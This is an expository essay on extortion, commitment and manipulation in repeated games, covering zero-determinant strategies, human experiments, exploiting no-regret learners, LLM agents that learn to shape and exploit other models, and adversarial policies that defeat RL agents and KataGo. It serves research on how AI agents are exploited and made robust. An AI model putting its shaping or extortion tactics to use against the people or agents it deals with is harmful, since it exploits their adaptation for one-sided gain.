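An agent in a commitment race has to bind itself and then convince others that it has done so. A simple enough machine needs to do neither, because it can only follow its rule. In a repeated game, a cleverer opponent can work out the rule and adapt to it, which may benefit whoever chose the machine.

Most work on such encounters uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

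| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who meet once both defect and each get 1. If they keep meeting, with no known end, a player's move in one round can affect the other's move in the next, and cooperation can become worthwhile. Payoffs in a repeated game are averages per round.

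### A machine that blackmails its opponent

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs only two states. An automaton makes no predictions, and its current state is its only record of the past.

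*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) matches a player limited to connected automata, in which every state can be reached from every other, against a player with no such limit. The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whichever automaton it faces. Roughly, it can experiment until it knows how the automaton works and then play the best response. The experiments don't lower its long-run payoff, because a finite number of bad rounds does not change the average of an endless game.

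Having a dominant strategy can hurt the unlimited player because it makes that player predictable. Whoever picks the machine can count on the opponent to adapt to it eventually, and can choose a machine that exploits this. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail", and it does not work in every game.

Suppose a machine alternates between defecting and cooperating as long as its opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the machine defects for the next five rounds, whatever the opponent does, and then resumes alternating, starting with a defection. It needs seven states, two for the alternation and five for the punishment.

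| Opponent's policy | Opponent's average | Machine's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 4 |
| Defect whenever the machine cooperates, and during the punishment | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

An opponent that complies gets 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5 a round. The best way to deviate is to accept 0 when the machine defects, defect in the next round for 5, and then get 1 in each of the five rounds of punishment. That makes 10 points in seven rounds, or about 1.43 a round. With four rounds of punishment, it would be 9 points in six rounds, the same average as complying, so five is the shortest punishment that makes compliance strictly better.

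If the clever player refuses to comply, it loses only 0.07 a round and the machine loses 2.57. But refusal can't change the machine, which will go on alternating and punishing forever. The prospect of refusal could only influence which machine the designers choose beforehand. If they expected the clever player to refuse unfair treatment, they would do better with tit-for-tat, which gives both players 3. The clever player is in the same position as the agent that simulates a human in the demand game and accepts $1.

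There is a limit to how often the machine can defect. If it defects in a fraction f of the rounds, a compliant opponent averages 3(1 − f). The opponent can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting, so complying is better for it only if f is below two thirds. The machine's average, 3 + 2f, is therefore less than 13/3, or about 4.33.

### What the clever player has to learn

Gilboa and Samet restrict their result to connected machines because some other machines never cooperate again after a defection. Suppose the opponent is a machine that either always cooperates or cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The best response to the first is to defect every time, for 5 a round, and the best response to the second is to cooperate every time, for 3. No strategy is best against both, because the clever player can tell them apart only by defecting, and if it is facing the second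 machine, it will get 1 a round from then on.

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such machines "vengeful". Their weaker standard for a best strategy gives the clever player a grace period, then compares its strategy only with others that began in the same way. A single strategy can meet this standard against every finite automaton.

Finding the best response can take a very long time. One of Fortnow and Whang's machines defects until its opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, which acts as a password, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. A machine with 21 states can have a password of 20 moves, and any search method will miss at least one password of that length in the first million rounds. A blackmailer wants a machine whose best response is easy to find, since an opponent can't give in to a demand it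 hasn't discovered.

The clever player loses its guarantee if the opponent can be any reasonably fast program, not just a finite automaton. Fortnow and Whang construct a reasonably fast program for the prisoner's dilemma that has a best response, but no computer program can play even a nearly best response to it, with or without a grace period.

### Why the machine loses in zero-sum games

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the player who wins when they differ is a machine that cannot randomise, an opponent that has learned how the machine works can match its coin in every round. Gilboa and Samet prove that in any repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can push the average payoff of any such automaton down to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself without randomising.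 In matching pennies, that level is −1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the machine can reward its opponent or withhold the reward, because the opponent can get up to 5 when the machine cooperates but at most 1 when it defects. In matching pennies, the opponent can win 1 whatever the machine shows, so the machine cannot reward compliance. It cannot protect itself with a password either, and Fortnow and Whang show that a fast program can learn to beat any finite automaton at this game in a manageable number of rounds.

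Beating the machine this thoroughly requires far more memory than the machine has. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, models both players as automata and gives one many more states, such as the square of the other's number. As both machines grow, the larger one's advantage in a zero-sum game shrinks to zero. Squaring the number of states only doubles the number of bits a machine can store.

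### Extortion with one round of memory

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that some of these strategies enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. For example, a player can make its gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 three times its opponent's gain. Press and Dyson call this extortion, and they call the multiple the extortion factor.

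These are X's probabilities for a factor of 3:

| Previous round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Probability that X cooperates next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is X's probability of cooperating next minus what X has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes average out to zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot go on rising or falling forever. The probabilities also make each change equal to

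[(X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1)] / 26.

After mutual cooperation, for instance, this is (2 − 6)/26 = −4/26. If the changes average zero, so does the expression in square brackets, and X's average gain over 1 is therefore three times Y's. Press and Dyson reach the same result by setting a determinant to zero, which is why these strategies are called zero-determinant strategies.

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y then averages 21/11 (about 1.91), the most it can get, and X averages 41/11 (about 3.73). If Y always defects, both end up with 1. Y can raise its own score only by raising X's by three times as much.

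A larger factor gives X more and leaves Y with less reason to cooperate. With a factor of 6, X gets 4 and Y gets 1.5, the same payoffs that the alternating machine and its compliant opponent get. As the factor grows without limit, X's payoff approaches 13/3 and Y's approaches 1, which are also the limits for the alternating kind of machine and its opponent.

The argument makes no assumption about how Y plays, so Y cannot escape by using a longer memory or by changing strategy every round. X reacts only to the last round, so any use Y makes of earlier rounds affects X just as random choices would. Some memory-one strategy for Y would give both players exactly the same average scores. Press and Dyson conclude that the player with the shorter memory effectively decides what kind of game the two are playing. This holds only while X keeps to its strategy. A long memory can still help Y find out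 what X is doing and respond if X changes strategy.

X can also fix Y's score at any level from 1 to 3. If X cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the order of the table, Y averages exactly 2 whatever it does. X cannot fix its own score in this way. But if Y learns, X could train it by varying Y's score to reward behaviour X likes.

### Accepting or refusing an ultimatum

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim, one of which is the evolutionary player, which adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering X's strategy. In their numerical trials with a factor of 5, evolutionary players that improved in small steps always ended up giving X its maximum score of 3.94 while getting 1.59 themselves. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

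The other kind of player has a theory of mind, here meaning that Y assumes X has its own strategy and can change it in response to Y. The game then becomes an ultimatum. At a factor of 3, Y can accept 1.91 a round or refuse to cooperate in the hope that X will settle for a lower factor. If Y refuses altogether, Y loses 0.91 a round and X loses 2.73.

This hope is reasonable only if X is paying attention. If X has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", in Press and Dyson's phrase, refusing only lowers Y's payoff. An extortioner that watches for signs of refusal therefore gives its victim a reason to refuse, and would do better if it visibly stopped watching. Y's theory of mind helps Y only if X is paying attention to what Y does.

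Extortioners do badly against each other because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once both have defected they keep defecting. Choosing between extortion and unconditional cooperation is therefore like playing Chicken. An extortioner gets 3.73 from a cooperator, who gets 1.91, while two cooperators get 3 each and two extortioners get 1 each. In a population of these two types, extortion earns more than cooperation only while fewer than four in nine are extortioners. Extortioners could avoid the problem by recognising one another and not trying to extort, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this would help only briefly, because opposing strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

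### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested extortion on 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing what kind of opponent it was. The payoffs were those in the first table, at 10 cents a point. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning they always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes forgave a defection and had an expected payoff no higher than their partner's. All four gave the students a financial reason to cooperate every time.

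| Program | Average earned per round | Long-run average if people always cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 19.2 cents | 37.3 cents |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 20.8 cents | 33.1 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents | 30 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents | 30 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, who averaged only about 13 cents a round against the stronger one. But both extortionate programs earned less than the generous ones, because people cooperated with them in 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent for the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with 1 in 30 of those facing generous programs.

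This refusal cost the students money. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants wrote afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) also found that learning aimed purely at one's own payoff could not explain how people behaved when fairness and profit conflicted.

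The students behaved much as Press and Dyson expect of players with a theory of mind, but they may not have been reasoning about the program's strategy. They cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22.0 per cent of the time otherwise. A habit of copying the partner's last move would produce the same pattern without any model of the opponent. The students did not know that the programs' strategies were fixed and that refusing to cooperate therefore could not win better terms.

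In a later experiment, people were easier to extort when they knew their opponent was a computer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play 60 or 500 rounds against the strongly extortionate or the strongly generous program. Only some of the students knew that they were playing a computer. Against students who knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Students cooperated with it in 56 per cent of the first 100 rounds and 76 per cent of the last 100.

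Both conditions were necessary. When the students did not know they were playing a computer, the generous program earned more, even over 500 rounds. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs did equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. The students may also have reasoned that a machine would not give way, although Wang and colleagues did not test whether knowing that a strategy is fixed has a separate effect. Under either explanation, an extortioner does better if its opponents know that it is a machine.

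People can also extort others. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a game in which only the second player can profit from defecting, while the first does better by cooperating as long as the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Mutual cooperation pays the second player 4. Ten of 29 second players averaged more than 4 when first players could see how often their current partner had cooperated in the past, but none of 27 did when first players saw only the partner's last move.

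A first player who sees one defection can't tell a partner who defects a quarter of the time from one who always defects. If first players tolerated single defections, second players would defect every time. Extortion works only if the victim can see what the extortioner has committed to.

Greater power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants had more power because they could replace a partner. The 13 of them who turned to extortion averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not. Without such an advantage, extortion tends to be a poor choice. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did, and came out ahead only through a €10 bonus for beating their partner.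 Extortion also becomes harder as more players take part, according to *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*.

Paying attention to the other player's payoff can help both sides more than extortion does. McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs of learners in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. When each learner changed its strategy only to raise its own payoff, about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. In other pairs, one learner instead tried to raise the total payoff when the two payoffs were about equal, and to narrow the gap when they were not. Most of these pairs ended up cooperating, although the other learner was still selfish. The fair-minded learner started to cooperate conditionally, which gave its partner a selfish reason to cooperate. This learner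 needs more information about the other side than a selfish one does, because it has to know its partner's payoff.

### When noisy decisions pay

A player can also gain from being bad at choosing. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, model two players who face the same game over and over. At each step, one of them, picked at random, works out how much it would gain by switching to its other action while its opponent stays put. If the gain is g, it switches with probability

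1 / (1 + e^(−βg)),

where β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. A player with β = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a very large β nearly always takes the better action.

Noisy decision-making can be an advantage in the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Chicken. The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* illustrates the game with a shared office kitchen that everyone wants clean but nobody wants to clean. In one of Couto and colleagues' examples, both players get 1 if both clean and 0 if neither does. If only one cleans, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5.

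Suppose a noisy player with β = 2 shares the kitchen with a sensitive one with β = 16. When the noisy player is cleaning alone, it would lose only 0.1 by stopping, so it stops 45 per cent of the times it reconsiders. Once it has stopped, the sensitive player would gain 0.1 by cleaning and starts 83 per cent of the times it reconsiders. When the sensitive player is cleaning alone, it stops only 17 per cent of the time. The noisy player would lose 0.5 by joining in, and joins in 27 per cent of the time. The sensitive player therefore spends more time cleaning alone than the noisy player does, which is the arrangement the noisy player prefers.

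The table shows the row player's average payoff for each pairing under this model.

| | Other is noisy | Other is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Noisy** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **Sensitive** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

A noisy player earns 0.74 against a sensitive opponent, which earns 0.63. If the player were sensitive too, it would earn less than 0.01 less, and its opponent would earn about 0.1 more. Against a noisy opponent, a player does better by being sensitive.

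When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve from zero in this game, it rose to about 5.6 and stopped. In most prisoner's dilemmas it kept rising, because sensitive players defect more often and earn more than noisy ones, although everyone's payoffs fall as the whole population becomes more sensitive. The exceptions are games with little temptation to defect on a cooperator, where a player who occasionally cooperates can lead its opponent to cooperate too.

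In some games where both players do best by cooperating but defecting is safer, the population split into a group that chose almost at random and a highly sensitive group, and both benefited. Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules, and for each rule they found games in which sensitivity settled at a finite level.

Noise of this kind is different from limited modelling. Both players in the model take the other's current action as given instead of predicting what the other will do. The noisy player has the same information as the sensitive one and makes the same comparison, but acts on it unreliably, and would do so even when deciding alone. When two options differ by 0.5, a player with β = 2 picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time. By contrast, Anna can still choose whatever is best given her beliefs when she cannot see Ben's car.

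Noise is also indiscriminate, so a noisy player sometimes abandons the arrangement that suits it best, whereas an agent that randomly rejects some demands for $9 still accepts every equal split. But noise does not depend on a reputation. The sensitive player in the kitchen responds only to whether the other player is cleaning and needs no beliefs about how that player decides, while Anna's blindness helps her only if Ben knows about it.

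## How adapting to an opponent invites manipulation

The sensitive player in the shared kitchen reacts only to what the other player is doing at that moment. Most learning systems also adjust to what happened in earlier rounds, including the opponent's moves. An opponent who knows how the learner adjusts can therefore choose moves to influence what it learns.

### Learning without regret

Much of the theory concerns a learner that keeps a simple tally. After each round, it works out what each of its actions would have earned against the move the opponent actually made. Its regret after n rounds is

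(1/n) × [max Σ u(a, bᵢ) − Σ u(aᵢ, bᵢ)],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the moves of the learner and the opponent in round i, the sums run over all n rounds, and the maximum runs over the learner's actions a. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to nothing as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. In the long run, it does at least about as well as if it had known the single best action from the start and always played it.

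Such a learner has to randomise, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. If the learner's choice were predictable, an adversary could always make that choice worth 0 and every other action worth 1. The learner would earn nothing, while some fixed action would have earned 1 in at least half the rounds. A standard solution, called exponential weights, makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most about 0.017 a round.

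A no-regret learner can become a follower even though it needs no model of what its opponent wants or how it thinks. Suppose Anna and Ben play Chicken every morning. Anna can't see Ben's car, and she lets a no-regret learner choose for her. Ben drives straight every time. The past results soon show that swerving would have earned her 1 a morning and driving straight 0, so she ends up swerving nearly always. She averages about 1 and Ben about 4, as if she had seen that his wheel was locked. Not seeing Ben's car helped Anna in a single encounter because his move could not influence hers, but in repeated play his past moves can.

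Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general version. Let V be the leader's payoff, meaning the most a player can average by committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other player best-responds to it. A strategic player can secure an average as close to V as it likes against any no-regret learner, provided that each of the learner's actions has some use. (If another action or mixture always did at least as well, the learner might never play the one the strategic player wants.)

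To do this, the strategic player repeats the leader's strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. Each alternative then lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose alternatives in only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. V is at least as high as the strategic player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

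The guarantee can fail when there are several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the strategic player gets less than it would as a leader whose followers play a Nash equilibrium. The learners' choices may become correlated, and the usual definition of a leader's payoff does not account for this.

### Taking more than the leader's payoff

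Ben cannot get more than 4 in Chicken, so Anna's learner loses no more to him than any follower would. Deng and colleagues show that V is also the most an opponent can get against any no-regret learner with only two actions, and against any no-regret learner in a game where the two players' payoffs add up to a constant. A learner with three actions can lose more. In this version of their example, the strategic player chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

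| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom against Right, for a payoff of 2. But a follower who expects Bottom more than half the time will choose Mid. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Right and always gets 0 against Left. The leader's payoff is therefore 0.

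Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the best running total. Real no-regret learners switch more gradually, but many common ones, including exponential weights, behave similarly. Deng and colleagues call these learners mean-based. The strategic player plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

| Rounds | Learner plays | Strategic player's payoff per round | Totals at the end for Left, Mid and Right |
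|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 (Top) | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 (Bottom) | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 (Bottom) | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

The strategic player averages 0.9 a round, although a leader could get only 0. Mid's total from the first half of the game is so low that the learner avoids it throughout the second half, even though it is then the best response in every round. Yet the learner has no regret by the usual measure, because it earns 0 in total and the best fixed action would also earn 0.

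A stricter measure, swap regret, reveals the mistake. It is how much more the learner would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, for example by playing Mid in every round in which it played Right. Here, that change would have earned the learner 450 more. For a no-swap-regret learner, the average gain from any such replacement shrinks to zero. Hartline explains that this protects the learner because it keeps a separate tally for the rounds in which it plays each action. When it moves to Right, it begins a new tally in which Mid is immediately ahead, so it soon switches to Mid, and the strategic player gets −2 a round.

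Deng and colleagues prove that no strategic player can average more than V in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the strategic player's moves form some mixture of Top and Bottom. Because the learner has no swap regret, Right must be close to a best response to that mixture. The strategic player therefore gets about what a leader would get by committing to the mixture, which is at most V. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid.

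This protection would not help Anna against Ben. It caps him at the leader's payoff, which he already gets, so she would still average 1. The protection can also take a long time to work. In one of Hartline's examples, the strategic player gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a small amount, say 0.01, for playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The leader's payoff is 0, because a follower always prefers Right if there is any chance of Up. But a learner whose regret is still 0.005 per round can give the strategic player an average of 0.5, because playing Left against Up loses the learner only 0.01 and gains its opponent 1.

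According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), for any learner that lacks low swap regret, there is some game in which a strategic player can take substantially more than V. Games in which players have private information, or move several times within a round, require conditions even stronger than low swap regret. Hartline describes a 2018 result in which a seller who deals repeatedly with a buyer using a mean-based learner can take everything the buyer would have gained from trading. This is more than a monopolist could earn from a buyer who simply best-responds.

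To exploit a learner, the strategic player has to know the learner's payoffs or find out by experiment how it responds. These experiments can be hardest to run on the learners that are easiest to exploit. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the leader's strategy grows only moderately with the number of actions against a no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against a mean-based one. A mean-based learner with a long history responds slowly when the other player's behaviour changes.

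### Opponent shaping

Someone who had studied the payoffs devised the plan of playing Top and then Bottom. In opponent shaping, a learner finds such plans itself by accounting for how its actions change what the other player learns. LOLA, an early method from 2018, predicts the opponent's next learning step and uses that prediction when updating its own strategy. Two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners usually end up defecting. But LOLA has to assume a learning rule for the opponent, and it predicts only one step ahead.

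*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping with language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D". The ordinary learner saw the rules and the result of the last round. Every 20 rounds, it used reinforcement learning to raise its own score, treating the other player as a fixed part of its environment.

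The shaper updated itself only after five such episodes, and its goal was to maximise its total score across all five. It also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred since the first episode. It could therefore learn to accept a lower score early on if this taught the opponent a habit that would pay later. After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average scores per round:

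| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected against a cooperator scored 4 instead of 5, with the other payoffs as before, so the shaper got almost the highest score possible. When Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with opponents that started out more or less cooperative, the shaper averaged 3.97 and its opponents between 0.01 and 0.07. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and then reduced it to almost nothing. In Chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training, and the opponent learned to give way.

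The shaper gained by taking more account of its opponent, so its success is not evidence for limited modelling. The shaper also saw a count of outcomes within each episode, but this extra information was not enough by itself. When one of two ordinary learners received the same count, both still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and they finished roughly even in matching pennies. In Chicken, the winner depended on how the models initially played. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that a shaper must be able to observe and respond to its opponent's learning from one episode to the next.

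The opponent lost by adapting, since it would have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. Even Press and Dyson's extortion strategies leave a victim that option, and a no-regret learner would eventually have taken it. Such a learner would also have avoided lasting losses in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which nobody can keep earning more than the leader's payoff of 0 against it. These language models were therefore poor learners as well as open to steering, and a better learner should lose much less to the same shaper.

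Being steered can also help the learner. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if the other also hunts hare. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hare, but shapers consistently led their opponents to hunt stag. In a prisoner's dilemma where the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, the shaper averaged 5.88 and its opponent 2.86, compared with 1 each for two ordinary learners.

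All these results come from one small model playing games with two moves and no conversation. Larger models that can reason at length or negotiate might be harder to shape, or better at shaping others.

### When both sides can be steered

If two players both adapt and each tries to exploit the other's adaptation, they can end up cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using small neural networks that play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per game. They first trained an agent against many randomly chosen memory-one strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within a single game, without any change to its network. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, using its readiness to adapt to push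 it into cooperating on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other, and each pushed the other into cooperating more.

The same thing happened without separate steps when agents played half their games against other learners and half against random memory-one strategies, and had to work out which kind of opponent they faced. When Weis and colleagues told the agents who their opponent was, both ended up defecting. Having less information left both players better off in this case because they learned to make up for it by inferring the opponent's strategy during play, which made it possible for others to influence them. Agents trained only against other learners, with no variety of opponents to tell apart, also ended up defecting.

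An agent can also finish adapting before it meets its opponent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open language models greedy in three games, and that the resulting agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that cooperated too readily. The researchers then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment instead of LOLA, because the computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters. In training, Advantage Alignment encourages actions that help the other player if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player if it has not.

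Piche and colleagues froze an agent trained in this way and let a greedy learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. The frozen agent has much the same advantage as the automaton that blackmails a clever opponent, since only the other side can adjust, but it offers fairer terms. It still responds to what the other player does within a game, but the other player can no longer change how it responds.

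### Harm that comes from error

An opponent can also exploit an agent that has stopped learning, if the agent reacts badly to something it sees. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robots in games such as You Shall Not Pass, in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The runner had learned by playing against a blocker that was learning at the same time. Gleave and colleagues then stopped the runner's learning and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3 per cent as many time steps as the runner's own training.

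The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the blocker caused the falls by replacing the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blind to the blocker |
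|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Adversarial blocker** | 86% | about 1% |

The blinded runner almost never lost to the adversarial blocker, but it did much worse against the normal blocker than the sighted runner did. On these figures, the blinded runner wins more often overall than the sighted one only if more than about 27 per cent of its opponents are adversarial.

This effect differs from that of Anna's blindness in Chicken, which helps her only if Ben knows about it. The adversarial blocker was the same in both columns of the table and had no information about the runner's blindness, so the runner's gain did not depend on the blocker having any. The game is also zero-sum, so seeing the blocker could not lower the runner's equilibrium payoff. The runner lost because it used the information badly, and a better runner would watch the blocker without falling over.

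Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not knock the runner over. Further training against the adversarial blocker cut its win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker that won at least as often as the first. The new blocker tripped the runner by lying in its way, so being unable to see the blocker would have helped the runner less against it.

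Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found a similar weakness in a simple game where only one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, so the other has to watch its movements for clues. They could not find an adversarial strategy until they let the players send each other one of 50 symbols, which had no other effect on the game. They could then train the informed player to score almost twice as much as it normally did. Its opponent could have ignored the symbols but had not learned to. Czempin and Gleave take this as support for the view that an agent becomes easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes.

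Stronger play does not remove the problem either. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, has lost to opponents that would be weak against anyone else. Players may pass in Go, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. Playing without looking ahead, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. With a simple rule against passing at the wrong time, it won all 1,600 games in a further test.

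Another kind of attack, in which the adversary lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones and then captures the ring, has been harder to stop. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that the original adversary stopped winning after KataGo's developer added examples of this attack to its training. The researchers then trained a new adversary that beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. Adversaries generally won less often when KataGo searched more, so here computing more of the opponent's possible moves protects the player. KataGo can't simply ignore its opponent, because playing Go requires looking at the other side's stones.

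### When only one side knows the game

The strategic player in Deng and colleagues' theorem knows the payoffs, while the learner needs to know only its own results. A player that starts without knowing the payoffs might be able to learn them during play and then act as the leader. Several earlier papers give methods for doing this, but they generally assume that the other player responds without considering what its responses reveal.

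*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) drops that assumption. Each player chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and a pair of algorithms is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching to another. If one player knows the game exactly, there is always an equilibrium in which that player gets its leader's payoff, V. The informed player plays the leader's strategy throughout, and the other uses a no-swap-regret learner. The learner ends up playing the best response, and the informed player cannot get more than V against it, so neither would gain by switching.

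The reverse does not hold, because in some games no equilibrium gives the less informed player the payoff it would get as leader, however many rounds they play. In the example below, the two games are equally likely, and only the row player knows which one they are playing.

| | Game 1: C | Game 1: D | Game 2: C | Game 2: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

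If the column player knew the game and could lead, it would choose C in game 1, where the row player always prefers A, and get 1. In game 2, it would choose D, the row player would reply with B, and the column player would get 2. Its average payoff as leader would therefore be 1.5.

To get this, the column player has to tell the games apart. Its own payoffs are the same in both, so it can learn which game it is in only from what the row player does. But in game 2, the row player gets 1 if the column player chooses C and at most 0.1 if it chooses D. The row player therefore does better by playing A in game 2 as well, so that the column player thinks they are in game 1. The column player could test this by choosing D, but it loses 32 whenever the row player keeps playing A.

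Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to a column player that starts with a good but imperfect hint about the game. However reliable the hint is, the column player still falls short for some payoffs. In these games, even unlimited time to study the opponent doesn't remove the disadvantage of ignorance.

The informed player's advantage is less certain if it, too, is unsure which game is being played. Suppose both players have only hints about which of two games they are in, and the column player's payoffs differ between the games while the row player's do not. The column player can then identify the game from its own first payoff, even if it started with the worse hint, and from then on it is the better informed player.

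An uninformed player may also work out which game it is in but be unable to use that knowledge, because the informed player would respond by switching to behaviour that gave nothing away. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the column player could reach its average of 1.5 if it learned from outside reports that became more accurate over time, instead of from the row player's behaviour, because the row player could not influence those reports.

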